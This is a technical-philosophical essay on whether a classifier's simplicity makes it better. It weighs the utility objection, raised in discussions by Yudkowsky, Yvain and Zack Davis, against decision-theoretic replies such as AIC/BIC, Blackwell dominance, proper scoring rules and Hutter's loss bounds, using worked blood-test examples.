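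Only the experiments with decision trees compare individual classifiers that fit the same training data. They support the simpler tree if the two trees are a random pair and the correct rule isn't too complex. They favour the larger tree if someone has added branches that the evidence supported. So the number of nodes is a useful guide to error only if we know something about how the trees were chosen or built.

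In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos turns this into a general proposal. He estimates a classifier's error from the steps of the search that found it, and two versions of the method significantly improved a program that learns rules. Under this approach, the same classifier can have a different expected error depending on how a learner arrived at it. He admits that this seems paradoxical but thinks it is correct. The classifier's actual risk doesn't depend on its history, but a good fit is better evidence if the learner tried ten rules than if it tried ten million. A long rule can therefore deserve more trust than a short one if it came from a much smaller search.

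## The objection that "better" needs a task or a utility function

Nearly all of these experiments score classifiers by counting errors, which treats every error as equally bad. By choosing this score, the experimenters decided what makes a classifier good before they compared any trees or networks. According to the utility objection, "better" has no meaning until someone makes a decision of this kind, and a measure of complexity can't replace that decision.

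### The exchange of August 2008

The proposal and the objection come from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, which criticised Bill Hibbard's plan to train machines to recognise human happiness from labelled examples. Many classifications fit the examples, and Yudkowsky argued that which one is correct depends on the preferences of whoever supplied the labels, not on the examples.

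One commenter agreed with the general point about AI but thought the argument led to relativism, the view that almost everything is just a point of view. The commenter read Yudkowsky as claiming that any classifier that agrees with the examples is as valid as any other. If that were true, learning from examples could never work, yet it often does. The commenter replied that some classifiers are better than others even when all fit the training data completely, and that "the most obvious criterion to use is the complexity of the classifier".

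This reading is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, who had written that the learner's inductive bias, rather than the examples, determines which classifier it picks, though perhaps not in the way the user wants. On that view, induction can still work when the bias suits the problem. But the proposal is worth considering whether or not it answers him.

It drew two replies. One commenter doubted that simplicity is independent of the mind that judges it, which is the problem of language again. On a computer with an advanced graphics card and an obsolete processor, the commenter argued, a 3D animation may be easier to program than a sorting routine. The other commenter, Yvain, wrote, "I don't think 'better' is meaningful outside the context of a utility function", and added that complexity isn't a utility function.

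Yvain's example used two classifiers from a well-known story about an army neural network. One picks out photographs that contain tanks, and the other picks out photographs taken on cloudy days. Yvain couldn't see which was more complex. Even if that were clear, Yvain would want the tank classifier in the anti-tank infantry and the cloud classifier at a company that installs solar panels, but ranking them by complexity gives the same order in both places.

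Yudkowsky had made a similar point earlier in the thread. Shane Legg, another participant, had predicted that a superintelligent machine would form very good abstractions. Yudkowsky objected that Legg was treating "good" as a property of the categories themselves, when it is "a ranking in your preference ordering relative to some decision task". (Legg answered that some abstractions help with a wide range of goals, which raises the question of whether prediction can be separated from value.)

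The infantry and the solar company disagree about which label is correct for a tank on a sunny day, and a mistake would have different consequences for each. A defender of complexity can partly answer the disagreement about labels by letting each user label the photographs for their own purpose, then giving each the simplest classifier that fits. But in the story, every photograph with a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every photograph without one on a sunny day, so both users would have chosen the same labels. The simplest classifier that fits is then the same for both, and it will be the wrong one for at least one of them.

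### What description length leaves out

A classifier's expected utility, which is its risk with the sign reversed, depends on the classifier, the distribution and the utility function. Its description length depends only on the classifier and the language used to describe it. Changing the distribution or the utility function can therefore change the expected utility without changing the length, so the expected utility can't be calculated from the length alone.

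For any two classifiers that disagree on at least one object, some distribution and loss function favour the first, and others favour the second. Suppose *h* labels an object 1, *g* labels it 0, and no other object ever turns up. Then *h* is always right if the correct label is 1, and *g* is always right if it is 0.

This proof is somewhat unsatisfying because it changes which labels are correct. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on the correct labels. If each classifier is right somewhere the other is wrong, we can still favour either one by changing how common those objects are. The exception is when one classifier is right wherever the two disagree, because then only someone who wanted errors would prefer the other.

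Changing how bad each kind of error is can be enough to change which of h1, h2 and h3 is best. Suppose the objects are blood samples and the label 1 means that a sample carries a virus. Object 101 carries it, and 110 and 011 do not. 101 and 110 each make up 10% of the samples, and 011 makes up 5%. The rest are the five objects in the training data, which all three classifiers label correctly. h1 gives a false alarm on 110, h2 gives a false alarm on 011, and h3 misses the virus in 101.

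A blood bank uses the label to decide which donations to throw away. A miss infects a patient and has a loss of 5, while a false alarm wastes a donation and has a loss of 1. A clinic uses the same label to decide who gets a treatment with dangerous side effects. For the clinic, a false alarm has a loss of 5, and a miss, which only delays the treatment, has a loss of 1.

| Classifier | Letters in the rule | Error rate | Average cost, blood bank | Average cost, clinic |
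|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| h2 | 4 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| h3 | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

h1 costs the blood bank a fifth as much as h3 does, and it costs the clinic five times as much. In general, h1 is cheaper than h3 when the cost of a miss times the frequency of 101 is larger than the cost of a false alarm times the frequency of 110. If 110 were three times as common as 101, a miss would have to cost more than three times as much as a false alarm before h1 was worth using.

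The ratio of the costs doesn't affect the choice between h1 and h2, because the only errors either one makes are false alarms. h2 is better for both institutions because 011 is rarer than 110. If the share of 011 rose from 5% to 20%, h1 would be better for both, though it would still be one letter long.

Length can be useful even though it isn't a utility function. Someone who has settled on a distribution and a loss function could treat length as evidence about which classifier will have the lower risk, just as people who know how much they mind getting wet can use a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. Whether length is good evidence depends on the matters already discussed, such as the prior and the language. The objection does rule out calling the shorter classifier better before anyone has said what it is for.

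### The penalty for complexity depends on the aim

A more moderate proposal is to count complexity as one consideration among several, which requires deciding how much weight to give it. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, argues that showing that simplicity breaks ties isn't enough, because the curves people want to compare almost never fit the data equally well. A useful theory of simplicity also has to specify how much loss of fit a given gain in simplicity justifies.

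Statisticians have at least two. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both score a family of curves, such as all straight lines or all parabolas:

AIC score = ln L − *k*

BIC score = ln L − *k* (ln *n*) / 2

*L* is the probability that the best-fitting curve in the family assigns to the data, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *n* is the number of data points. A higher score is better.

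With 1,000 data points, AIC subtracts 1 from ln L for each parameter, and BIC subtracts about 3.45. Suppose that moving from straight lines to parabolas adds one parameter and raises ln L by 2, so the best parabola makes the data about 7.4 times as probable as the best line does. The parabolas then score 1 higher than the lines under AIC but 1.45 lower under BIC, even though the families, the data and the measure of complexity are the same. With 54 data points or fewer, a gain of 2 would have favored the parabolas under BIC too, because BIC's penalty per parameter, unlike AIC's, grows with the amount of data.

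AIC and BIC differ because they come from different ideas of what makes a theory a good choice. In the framework behind AIC, as Sober describes it, a scientist uses the data to pick one curve from a family and then predicts new data with it. The best family is the one with the highest expected predictive accuracy. BIC comes from a Bayesian proposal by Gideon Schwarz, and for Bayesians the more plausible theory is the more probable one.

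These aims can conflict. Sober compares the hypothesis that two quantities are related by *y* = *a* + *bx* with the hypothesis that they are related by *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². The first is a special case of the second, with *c* equal to 0, which makes it more specific. It can't be the more probable of the two, because whenever it is true, the second is true as well. But it can easily predict better, because an estimate of *c* from a small amount of data may be mostly noise. (Bayesians can make the comparison fairer by excluding *c* = 0 from the second hypothesis, much as Shiffrin and colleagues delete shared members from the larger class.) Someone who needs a forecast for next week and someone who wants to know whether the relation is really curved therefore have different reasons to penalize the inclusion of *c*, and no reason to use the same penalty.

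Thomas Kuhn went further and claimed that the weight a scientist gives to each virtue of a theory is a matter of taste. Sober replies that scientists do differ in temperament, but one trade-off between the virtues could still be the best. He seems right, and this limits the utility objection. Once somebody has stated an aim precisely enough, mathematics rather than taste may determine the penalty for complexity. Somebody still has to choose the aim, though, and Sober himself suspects that no single justification for simplicity works for every problem.

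### Wanting simplicity for its own sake

People also choose simple theories for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Sober mentions that a simpler theory may be more pleasing, easier to understand or remember, or easier to test. He also allows that simplicity might be valuable for its own sake. Asking why it matters would then be like asking why one should be rational, which may have no non-circular answer. Domingos had accepted simplicity as a goal in roughly this sense. So complexity can be part of a utility function, though it isn't one itself.

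In the blood example, suppose the laboratory has to run a separate test for each attribute. Then h1 needs one test per sample, for *a*, and h2 needs two, for *b* and then for either *c* or *a*. For the blood bank, h2's errors cost 0.05 less per sample than h1's, so the extra test is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.05. For the clinic the difference is 0.25, so the extra test is worth five times as much. The value of simplicity therefore depends on how the classifier is used, as the cost of errors does.

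This kind of simplicity has an advantage over the kind that is supposed to indicate truth. Replacing *a* with *a′* caused trouble because nothing determined which language was right. Here the laboratory's price list determines the language, so nobody has to decide which attribute is more natural. If the only tests on sale measured *a′*, *b′* and *c′* instead of *a*, *b* and *c*, h2 would take one test and h1 would take two, so h2 would be the simpler rule for the laboratory's purposes.

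But different purposes call for different measures. An inspector who has to check a rule by hand wants it to be short in a language the inspector can read, whereas the maker of a small device may care only about memory. The choice of measure can change which theory is simpler, as one of Sober's examples shows. Psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own benefit, posits one kind of ultimate desire where its rival posits two, so it is simpler if we count desires. But egoism also requires people to believe that helping others will benefit them, and its rival doesn't, so egoism is less simple if we count beliefs.

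Sometimes a simpler model is no less accurate. Zack Davis gives an example in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), an essay on whether people are free to define categories as they like. The objects on a factory conveyor belt are mostly either "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and contain the metal vanadium, or "rubes", which are neither blue nor egg-shaped and contain no vanadium. Sensors rate blueness and egg shape on eight-point scales and record whether vanadium is present. A table with a probability for every combination of readings has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries.

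In this example the three readings are independent of each other within each category, so a programmer can replace the big table with a few small ones. These record how common each category is (including a third category for odd objects) and how each reading varies within it. Davis counts 127 numbers in the big table and 57 in the small ones. (He leaves out the last entry of the big table, because the others determine it, but keeps such entries in the small tables. Without them, the small tables have 47 numbers.) With ten eight-point scales, the big table would need more than a billion entries and the small ones 243.

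The small tables give the same predictions as the big one, so preferring them requires only a utility function that penalizes wasted storage. Because the predictions are the same, the example can't support the simplicity proposal, which concerns classifiers that give different predictions.

### Equally accurate models

When several models have nearly the same accuracy, it seems reasonable to choose the simplest. If every model in a set is within one percentage point of the most accurate, taking the shortest loses at most one point of accuracy. This policy doesn't require believing that short models are more often right. A set as varied as the one that Marx and colleagues found for the COMPAS records might also contain a model short enough for a defendant's lawyer to check.

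But grouping models that are "equally accurate" assumes that all errors cost the same. h1 and h3 are both wrong about 10% of the blood samples, so they would be in the same set, but h3 costs the blood bank five times as much. Two larger models that each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases can also differ in cost. With the blood bank's costs, a model with 80 misses and 20 false alarms costs 420 in total, and one with 20 misses and 80 false alarms costs 180. Someone who grouped models by accuracy and then kept the shortest could end up with the one that costs 420. Grouping the models by average cost avoids this, but it requires choosing the loss function first.

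Even with the right loss function, the average loss doesn't show whom the errors affect. A court that picks the shortest of the competing COMPAS models is using the length of a formula to decide the cases on which those models disagree. That may be no worse than picking a model at random, and the lawyer can at least check the shorter formula, but the defendant has no reason to think it is right about them.

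### Values that choose what to predict

People who accept the utility objection sometimes draw the much stronger conclusion that any way of sorting things is as good as any other if someone prefers it. Davis wrote his essay against this conclusion. He distinguishes a utility function over how well a model performs on particular data from one over features of the model itself.

Yudkowsky and Davis both use poison as an example of the first kind. A chemist who had never heard of human beings would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. People do it because they care about human health. But once they have decided to predict what will harm a person, human biochemistry determines which substances belong in the group, and preferring a different boundary won't make cyanide safe to drink. The boundary also depends on whose health they care about, since the theobromine in chocolate is harmless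 to people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog.

Davis shows with a small calculation how such a choice affects the ranking of categories. Someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 8 at random. You can learn either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is in the lower half (1–4) or the upper half (5–8). Either answer rules out four of the eight numbers, so each is worth one bit. Davis then calculates the average squared error of the best guess at the number. The table adds a second task, predicting which side of a street a house is on when odd numbers are on one side and even numbers on the other. Its errors are also squared, with the two sides coded as 0 and 1.

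| What you learn | Squared error for the size of the number | Squared error for the side of the street |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Odd or even | 5.00 | 0 |
| Lower or upper half | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Odd and even are almost useless categories for guessing the size but perfect for finding the house, where the two halves are useless. If only oddness matters, 2 is more like 12,342 than like 3. In the comments on the essay, Davis also concluded from the example that the choice of feature "is doing all the work".

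A change of values doesn't always change the ranking, however. In the factory example, Davis compares the natural categories with a version that has irregular, "squiggly" boundaries and puts some objects in odd places. The natural categories give a lower squared error whether or not anyone cares about colour. If blueness, shape and vanadium all matter, the error is 13.63 before anyone knows the category, 1.38 with the natural categories and 4.12 with the squiggly ones. If nobody cares about colour, the corresponding errors are 6.94, 0.69 and 1.81.

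The two examples differ in how their features are related. In the factory, blue objects tend to be egg-shaped, so a category that predicts one feature well also predicts the other well. Among the numbers from 1 to 8, each half contains two odd numbers and two even ones, so knowing which half a number is in doesn't help predict the side of the street. The utility objection is much weaker in a world more like the factory.

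One commenter on Davis's essay pointed out that squared error is itself a choice. A manufacturer of precise electronics needs to know how much the purity of a gold bar might vary, and a seller judged only by squared error has no incentive to state the variation. Scoring the seller by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual purity would create that incentive. Davis agreed in another comment that he had no proof that squared error was the right measure, and wondered whether the exact measure might matter as little as the base of a logarithm.

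### Values placed on the category itself

The second kind of value comes from using a particular boundary, regardless of what it predicts. Davis presents the argument as a dialogue in which his opponent says that using the squiggly boundary has enough utility for them to outweigh its less accurate predictions. On this view, people can define a word however they want if they are willing to accept the drawbacks.

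Davis asks where such a preference would come from. Any behaviour can be explained by saying that the agent likes behaving that way, so the explanation is empty. He compares this with an agent that plays for money in a game with a switch. A coin toss decides whether the game pays anything. If it does, the agent gets $100 when the switch is off, and when it is on, $110 unless a die shows a six. The agent pays a dollar to turn the switch on before the toss and, after winning the toss, pays another dollar to turn it off again. It has spent two dollars to put the switch back where it started. No utility function for money alone explains this, though the agent could also care about something else, such as switches being off after midnight.

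In the same way, Davis argues, people who use a category that predicts badly must care about something besides prediction, and most likely they stand to gain from other people's mistakes. Suppose the engineer who programs the factory's sorter also owns a share of the company that supplies the objects. The factory pays the supplier $2 for each object the sorter classifies as a blegg and $1 for each one it classifies as a rube. Davis scores each set of categories by its squared error minus the supplier's revenue in cents, so a lower score is better for the engineer. The natural categories score −142.62 and the squiggly ones −151.57.

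His figures imply that the squiggly boundary raises the supplier's revenue from 144 cents per object to about 156 and raises the squared error by 2.74. The engineer's scoring counts each unit of squared error as a one-cent loss. If each unit counted for more than about 4.3 cents, the natural categories would score higher even for the engineer. At the other extreme, an engineer who cared only about revenue would call everything a blegg. Davis regards the points between these extremes as partial deception.

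Davis's opponent in the dialogue answers that this concedes the argument, since the squiggly boundary does serve the engineer's goals better. Davis agrees, but only in the sense that lying can serve someone's goals. He compares two dealers who each deliver 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars, but whose receipts list 60 gold and 20 silver. One dealer is lying, while the other uses "gold" to mean gold bars plus silver bars with odd serial numbers. A buyer who knows either dealer's habits expects a third of the bars described as gold to be silver, so Davis sees no functional difference between the lie and the redefinition.

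Several commenters disagreed. One asked how a category could deceive anyone if the speaker is open about its boundary. Another argued that if someone announces that "book" will now cover vegan chocolate bars as well as books, listeners still have a fairly good idea of what to expect, but they don't if the announcement is that it will cover books and a few random other things. These commenters seem to have the stronger argument. The two dealers are the same only to a buyer who can't see the serial numbers. A buyer who can see them knows exactly which bars the honest dealer's "gold" includes, but learns nothing from them about which bars the liar's "gold" includes.

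Another commenter imagined "neural fireplaces", devices that make everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. If most people would be equally happy with either these or a real fire, it saves time to tell an architect "put in a fireplace" and let the architect choose the cheapest kind. Davis accepted this, as long as people defend the wide category by saying that the experience of a fire is what matters, and not by saying that the head of the company that makes the devices is a friend who would otherwise be sad.

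The commenter replied that pleasing the friend can also count as a feature, since "things our friend wants us to treat alike" is a definite category. Davis answered that such a category is "thin", meaning that nothing else about an object follows from its membership. People would then seem to have little reason to want the label unless they hoped to benefit from what the word used to imply. This is probably true of most cases, but it is a claim about people's motives. The commenter pointed out that customers might knowingly buy the devices out of sympathy, in which case no one is deceiving them.

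So Davis's distinction doesn't refute the utility objection, and he admits that no rule of rationality forbids the engineer's choice. But it's still useful to ask whether a utility function offered in defence of a classifier concerns what happens when people act on the labels, or only the labels themselves. The harm from misses and false alarms in the blood example is of the first kind. Taking it into account can reverse the ranking of h1 and h3, but doesn't change which samples contain the virus.

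A preference for short classifiers fits awkwardly into this scheme. It concerns a feature of the classifier itself, so it is the kind of preference Davis distrusts. But he distrusts such preferences because they lack an innocent motive, and saving money on storage, laboratory tests or inspection is one. A laboratory that uses h1 to avoid a second test misleads nobody if it publishes the error rate. If it chose h1 because it was cheap but told doctors that it was the most accurate, it would be doing what the engineer did.

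### Purposes within science

Some philosophers still want a sense of "better" that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so that "green" is just a better concept than "grue". They usually suggest that "green" corresponds to a more natural property. Pérez Carballo (2019) argues in *Conceptual Evaluation* that naturalness can't be what makes a concept good for gaining knowledge, even if some properties really are more natural than others. One difficulty is that philosophers often take the fully natural properties to be the smallest set that fixes all the other facts, which excludes properties from the higher-level sciences, such as being a gene. Biologists could hardly do without the concept of a gene. To count such concepts as good, naturalness would have to come in degrees that match what is useful in each science.

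He notes that philosophers usually compare concepts relative to a specific purpose, and he leaves open whether they always have to. The purpose can be theoretical rather than practical, such as helping scientists form theories that are accurate, explain a lot and lead to new discoveries. He also discusses the philosopher Ingo Brigandt's view that some concepts have a purpose built in. On this view, the classical gene concept exists to explain patterns of inheritance, and a concept that nobody used for that purpose would be a different concept.

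If Brigandt is right, the utility objection needs a small correction, because people can compare two gene concepts without supplying a purpose of their own. The same may be true of a tank classifier, since hardly anyone would build one without wanting to know where the tanks are. But the three digits that h1, h2 and h3 apply to have no built-in purpose. One of these rules can be better than another only after someone decides that the digits stand for something, such as blood tests or indicator lights, and that somebody will act on the label.

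## Comparisons that hold for every utility function

The main reply to the utility objection is that even if "better" means nothing without a utility function, some comparisons come out the same way for every utility function in a wide range, so nobody has to choose one first. An army and a museum want to find tanks for different reasons, but both would prefer a detector that misses fewer tanks and raises fewer false alarms.

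### Prediction as a common currency

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one participant argued that good abstractions exist independently of the observer because an abstraction is valuable to the extent that it helps someone predict the future. Mass, for example, gives good predictions when combined with a physical law. Legg's version still involved goals, since it held that good abstractions help with a wide range of them. He also thought that an intelligent agent should notice regularities that have no obvious use yet, because its goals or surroundings might change. For instance, he knew from the story of Socrates that hemlock is poisonous, though he never expected to encounter a case of hemlock poisoning.

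Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that in principle the only structure worth thinking about is structure that helps with decisions, but "in practice we can usually factor out the predictive structure". People do the same with probabilities when they estimate the chance of an event before asking how much it matters.

His reservation was that people sometimes draw boundaries they don't need for prediction because of their terminal values, the things they want for their own sake. He imagined seeing a motorcyclist without a helmet speeding between cars, and thinking that this person needs to be wearing one. He has that thought because he cares about human life, and it plays no part in his prediction that the rider will carry on without a helmet and may well die. The example is less clear than he suggests, since whether a helmet would save the rider is a factual question with a predictable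 answer, although the question is only worth asking if somebody cares about the rider.

### Right wherever the other is right

In the simplest case, one classifier correctly labels every object that another does, and at least one more. The first then dominates the second, meaning that it is at least as good for everyone who prefers a correct label to a wrong one on each object, no matter how common each object is or how bad each error is.

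In the blood example, object 101 carries the virus and 110 and 011 don't. h1, h2 and h3 each get a different one of these three wrong, so none of them dominates another. The rule "*a* and (*c* or not *b*)" gets all three right and fits the training data, so it dominates h1, h2 and h3. It has three letters, while h1 has only one.

The rule "*a* or (*b* and *c*)" also has three letters and fits the training data, but it raises false alarms on both 110 and 011. h1 raises only the first and h2 only the second, so both dominate the rule. h1 is shorter than it, while h2, with four letters, is longer.

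The comparison holds for a wide range of utility functions, but not all of them. For example, a laboratory that pays for each test could reasonably prefer h1 to a rule that never makes a mistake. This kind of dominance is also rare between trained classifiers, because each usually gets some objects right that the other gets wrong.

### Blackwell's theorem

More comparisons become possible if users care only how often each kind of error happens, not which objects it affects. A classifier's output is then a signal about the true label, and comparing two classifiers means comparing how useful their signals are.

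*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) addresses a general version of this question, using a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. The world is in one of several states. An experiment produces an outcome, with probabilities that depend on the state. A user sees the outcome, chooses an action and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the state. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions and losses, it allows the user to achieve any expected losses that the other allows. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) restates the definition using decision problems, each made up of a prior over the states, a set of actions and a reward function. The more informative experiment allows at least as high an expected reward in every decision problem.

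Checking every decision problem one by one would take forever. The theorem replaces them all with a single condition, which is that the second experiment is a garbling of the first. To garble an experiment, take its outcome and replace it at random with another, using probabilities that depend on the outcome but not on the true state. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes the condition as

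*PM* = *Q*

where each row of *P* and *Q* gives the probabilities of the outcomes in one state, and *M* gives the probabilities of the random replacements.

One half of the proof is easy. Someone who has *P* can carry out the random replacement with dice and then do whatever a user of *Q* would do. So *Q* can't be more useful than *P*.

The other half of the proof shows that if *P* is at least as good as *Q* in every decision problem, then a single garbling turns *P* into *Q* exactly. Börgers uses a game between two players. The first looks for a decision problem in which *Q* does better, and the second chooses a garbling of *P*. If the second player has a good enough reply to each decision problem, then by a standard theorem about games, one garbling is good enough against all of them. If this garbled version of *P* produced some outcome more often than *Q* does in some state, the first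 player could win by attaching a loss only to that outcome in that state. So the garbled version never produces any outcome more often than *Q* does, and since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the two must be identical.

In 1951 Blackwell proved this half only for two states, which is enough for classifiers that answer 0 or 1. Sherman and Stein then extended the result to any experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that does not require finitely many outcomes.

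### Three virus detectors

Suppose three detectors test blood samples for a virus. The table gives the share of infected samples that each detector flags (its true-positive rate) and the share of healthy samples that it flags (its false-positive rate). The last two columns give the probability that a sample is infected after each result, assuming half of all samples are infected.

| Detector | Infected samples flagged | Healthy samples flagged | Infected, if not flagged | Infected, if flagged |
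|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 11.1% | 81.8% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 29.6% | 92.3% |

Blackwell gives a test for yes-or-no signals like these. One signal is more informative than another exactly when the range between its last two numbers contains the other's range. A's range, from 11.1% to 81.8%, contains B's, so A dominates B. Keeping about 76% of A's flags and flagging about 19% of the samples A passes would reproduce B's rates.

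That result is no surprise, because A makes fewer errors of both kinds. C's range barely contains B's too, even though C misses 40% of infected samples and B misses only 30%. A user can get B's rates from C by dropping about 1% of its flags and adding flags to about 26% of the samples it passes. So nobody, including someone who worries mainly about misses, has a reason to prefer B to C unless B is cheaper.

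Neither A nor C dominates the other. A sample that A passes is very likely to be healthy, and a sample that C flags is very likely to be infected. Suppose that 10% of samples are infected, that a miss costs *m* and that a false alarm costs *f*. The average costs per sample are

- A: 0.01*m* + 0.18*f*
- C: 0.04*m* + 0.045*f*

A is better only if *m* is more than 4.5 times *f*. The blood bank should use A, because for it a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were only twice as bad, C would be better. For the clinic, a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, so the best policy is to ignore both detectors and treat nobody. If a miss is more than 72 times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to ignore both detectors and treat every sample as infected.

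The threshold of 4.5 also depends on how common the virus is. If half the samples were infected, A would be better whenever a miss was more than half as bad as a false alarm.

*Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states that if one utility function strictly favours the first of two signals and another strictly favours the second, neither signal can be a garbling of the other. The theorem therefore gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls this order "quite demanding" because many experiments aren't comparable under it, and proposes a more permissive one.

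With more than two states, the order is more fragile. Suppose a patient is healthy, a carrier or acutely ill, and a test comes out positive with probability 0, 50% or 100% in the three states. This test dominates one with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, which is the same test with noise added. But it doesn't dominate a test with 25%, 51% and 75%, because every garbling of the first test puts the middle probability exactly halfway between the other two. Blackwell uses an example of this kind to show that an arbitrarily small change can destroy the relation.

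### Where complexity comes in

The theorem's only inputs are the probabilities of each outcome in each state. Complexity is not an input, and a classifier's rates don't depend on how many letters its rule has.

In the blood example, h1 and h2 are each right about some samples that the other gets wrong, so neither dominates the other object by object. But both catch every infected sample, and h2 raises fewer false alarms, so h2 dominates h1 as a signal about infection, even though its rule is longer. h3 isn't comparable with either, because it never raises a false alarm but misses some infected samples.

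(This assumes that all false alarms cost the same. Someone who particularly needed the blood in 011 could still prefer h1.)

Dominance can also settle the practical question of whom to sample. Blackwell considers an investigator who knows how common two characteristics are and wants to know whether they are independent or overlap to some other definite extent. Suppose 5% of people have a certain gene and 20% have a certain disease. The investigator can examine a fixed number of people, picking each from one of four groups: people with the gene, people without it, people with the disease and people without it. Picking everyone from the rarest group, the people with the gene, is best whatever the investigator will do with the answer. Picking people without the gene is the least informative choice, and the theorem doesn't rank the two disease groups against each other.

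### Probability forecasts

A classifier that answers only 0 or 1 has already decided how to trade one kind of error against the other. A forecast of the probability leaves this decision to the user. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives the rule for two labels. If correct labels cost nothing, the user should answer 1 when the probability of 1 is above

*f* / (*f* + *m*)

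The threshold is 1/6 for the blood bank and 5/6 for the clinic. If the forecast for a sample is 40%, the blood bank throws the donation away and the clinic withholds the treatment. Both make the best use of the same forecast, and the forecaster didn't need to know about either of them.

How should one grade such forecasts? A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is the label and *p* is the forecast. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

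*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The logarithmic rule, with a penalty of −ln of the probability given to the label that occurred, is proper too. Absolute error isn't. If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.42, but a forecast of 100% has only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Under every proper scoring rule, the true probability is the best forecast, but which of two imperfect forecasts is better can depend on the rule. Suppose that 10% of samples are infected and that two forecasters use Bayes' theorem to turn the answers of A and C into probabilities.

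| Forecast based on | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.090 | 0.469 |
| A | 0.070 | 0.324 |
| C | 0.064 | 0.339 |

C scores better under the quadratic rule and A scores better under the logarithmic rule because the two rules weight users differently. The quadratic penalty is, up to a factor of two, the average loss for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The logarithmic rule gives much more weight to users with thresholds near 0 or 1, who care a lot about whether a sample that looks safe really is. Choosing a scoring rule is therefore still a way of choosing a utility function, though a less obvious one.

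The table also shows that counting bits of information doesn't tell us which classifier is better for every utility function. A removes 0.145 bits of uncertainty and C removes 0.130, yet C is more useful to many people. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) similarly argues that comparing channels by capacity, the most information a channel can carry, doesn't fit a framework in which people compare expected utilities.

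When signal A dominates signal B, a forecaster who uses A will score at least as well on average as one who uses B, under any proper scoring rule. This follows from another of the equivalent conditions that Börgers proves. For any convex function of a user's beliefs (one whose graph never bends downwards), the average over the beliefs that A might produce is at least as high as the average over those that B might produce. The best payoff a user can expect is a convex function of the user's beliefs, and so is the best score a forecaster can expect under a proper rule.

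### A nearly correct forecast serves every bounded loss

Forecasts are hardly ever exactly right, so the reply also has to cover forecasts that are only close to the truth. Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability of an outcome *x* and *q*(*x*) for the forecast. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(*x*) ln( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

This is the forecaster's expected excess penalty under the logarithmic rule, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

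Suppose that every loss is between 0 and 1. Let *y* be the action that looks best according to the forecast and *z* the one that really is best. The user's regret is the expected loss of *y* minus that of *z*, under the true probabilities:

regret = Σ *p*(*x*) [ loss(*x*, *y*) − loss(*x*, *z*) ]

Under the forecast's probabilities the same sum is zero or negative, because *y* looked at least as good as *z*. Subtracting it can only make the total larger, so

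regret ≤ Σ ( *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*) ) [ loss(*x*, *y*) − loss(*x*, *z*) ]

The expression in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most the sum of the absolute differences between *p* and *q*. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2 × KL). So

regret ≤ √(2 × KL)

A forecast with a divergence of 0.02 nats therefore has a regret of at most 0.2 for every loss function with values between 0 and 1.

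This limit isn't very loose. If the true probability is 50% and the forecast is 40%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. Only users with thresholds between 40% and 50% will choose differently than they would with a perfect forecast, and the most any of them loses is about 0.17.

This limit depends on losses staying between 0 and 1. If losses can reach 1,000, the regret scales with them and the limit becomes 200. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion when it is really one in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.013 nats. But if the disaster would cost a million, a user who trusts the forecast will refuse to pay 1 for full protection and face an expected loss of 1,000.

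### The strongest version for simplicity priors

Hutter extends this result from a single forecast to a whole sequence. The forecaster predicts with a weighted average over a list of candidate sources, as Solomonoff's predictor does. The total expected divergence, D, is at most ln(1/*w*) if the true source is on the list with weight *w*.

Now let a user choose the action that looks best at every step. Write L for the total expected loss of someone who knows the true source. Hutter proves that the user's total exceeds L by at most

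D + √(4LD + D²)

This holds for every loss function with values between 0 and 1. For a source with a 100-bit program under Solomonoff's prior, D is at most about 69, which gives these limits:

| Total loss of someone who knows the source | Most that the user can lose on top of it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 139 |
| 10,000 | 1,736 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,720 |

In relative terms, the extra loss falls from 17% in the second row to 1.7% in the third and keeps falling towards zero. An earlier limit by Merhav and Feder, √(2*n*D) for *n* predictions, is weaker when the informed user does well. If the 10,000 in the second row came from 100,000 predictions, their limit would be about 3,723.

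This is probably the best answer a defender of simplicity priors can give to the utility objection. Somebody can build the predictor without knowing what its users want, and every user with bounded losses will eventually do almost as well with it as with the true distribution. The utility function is needed only when the user picks an action.

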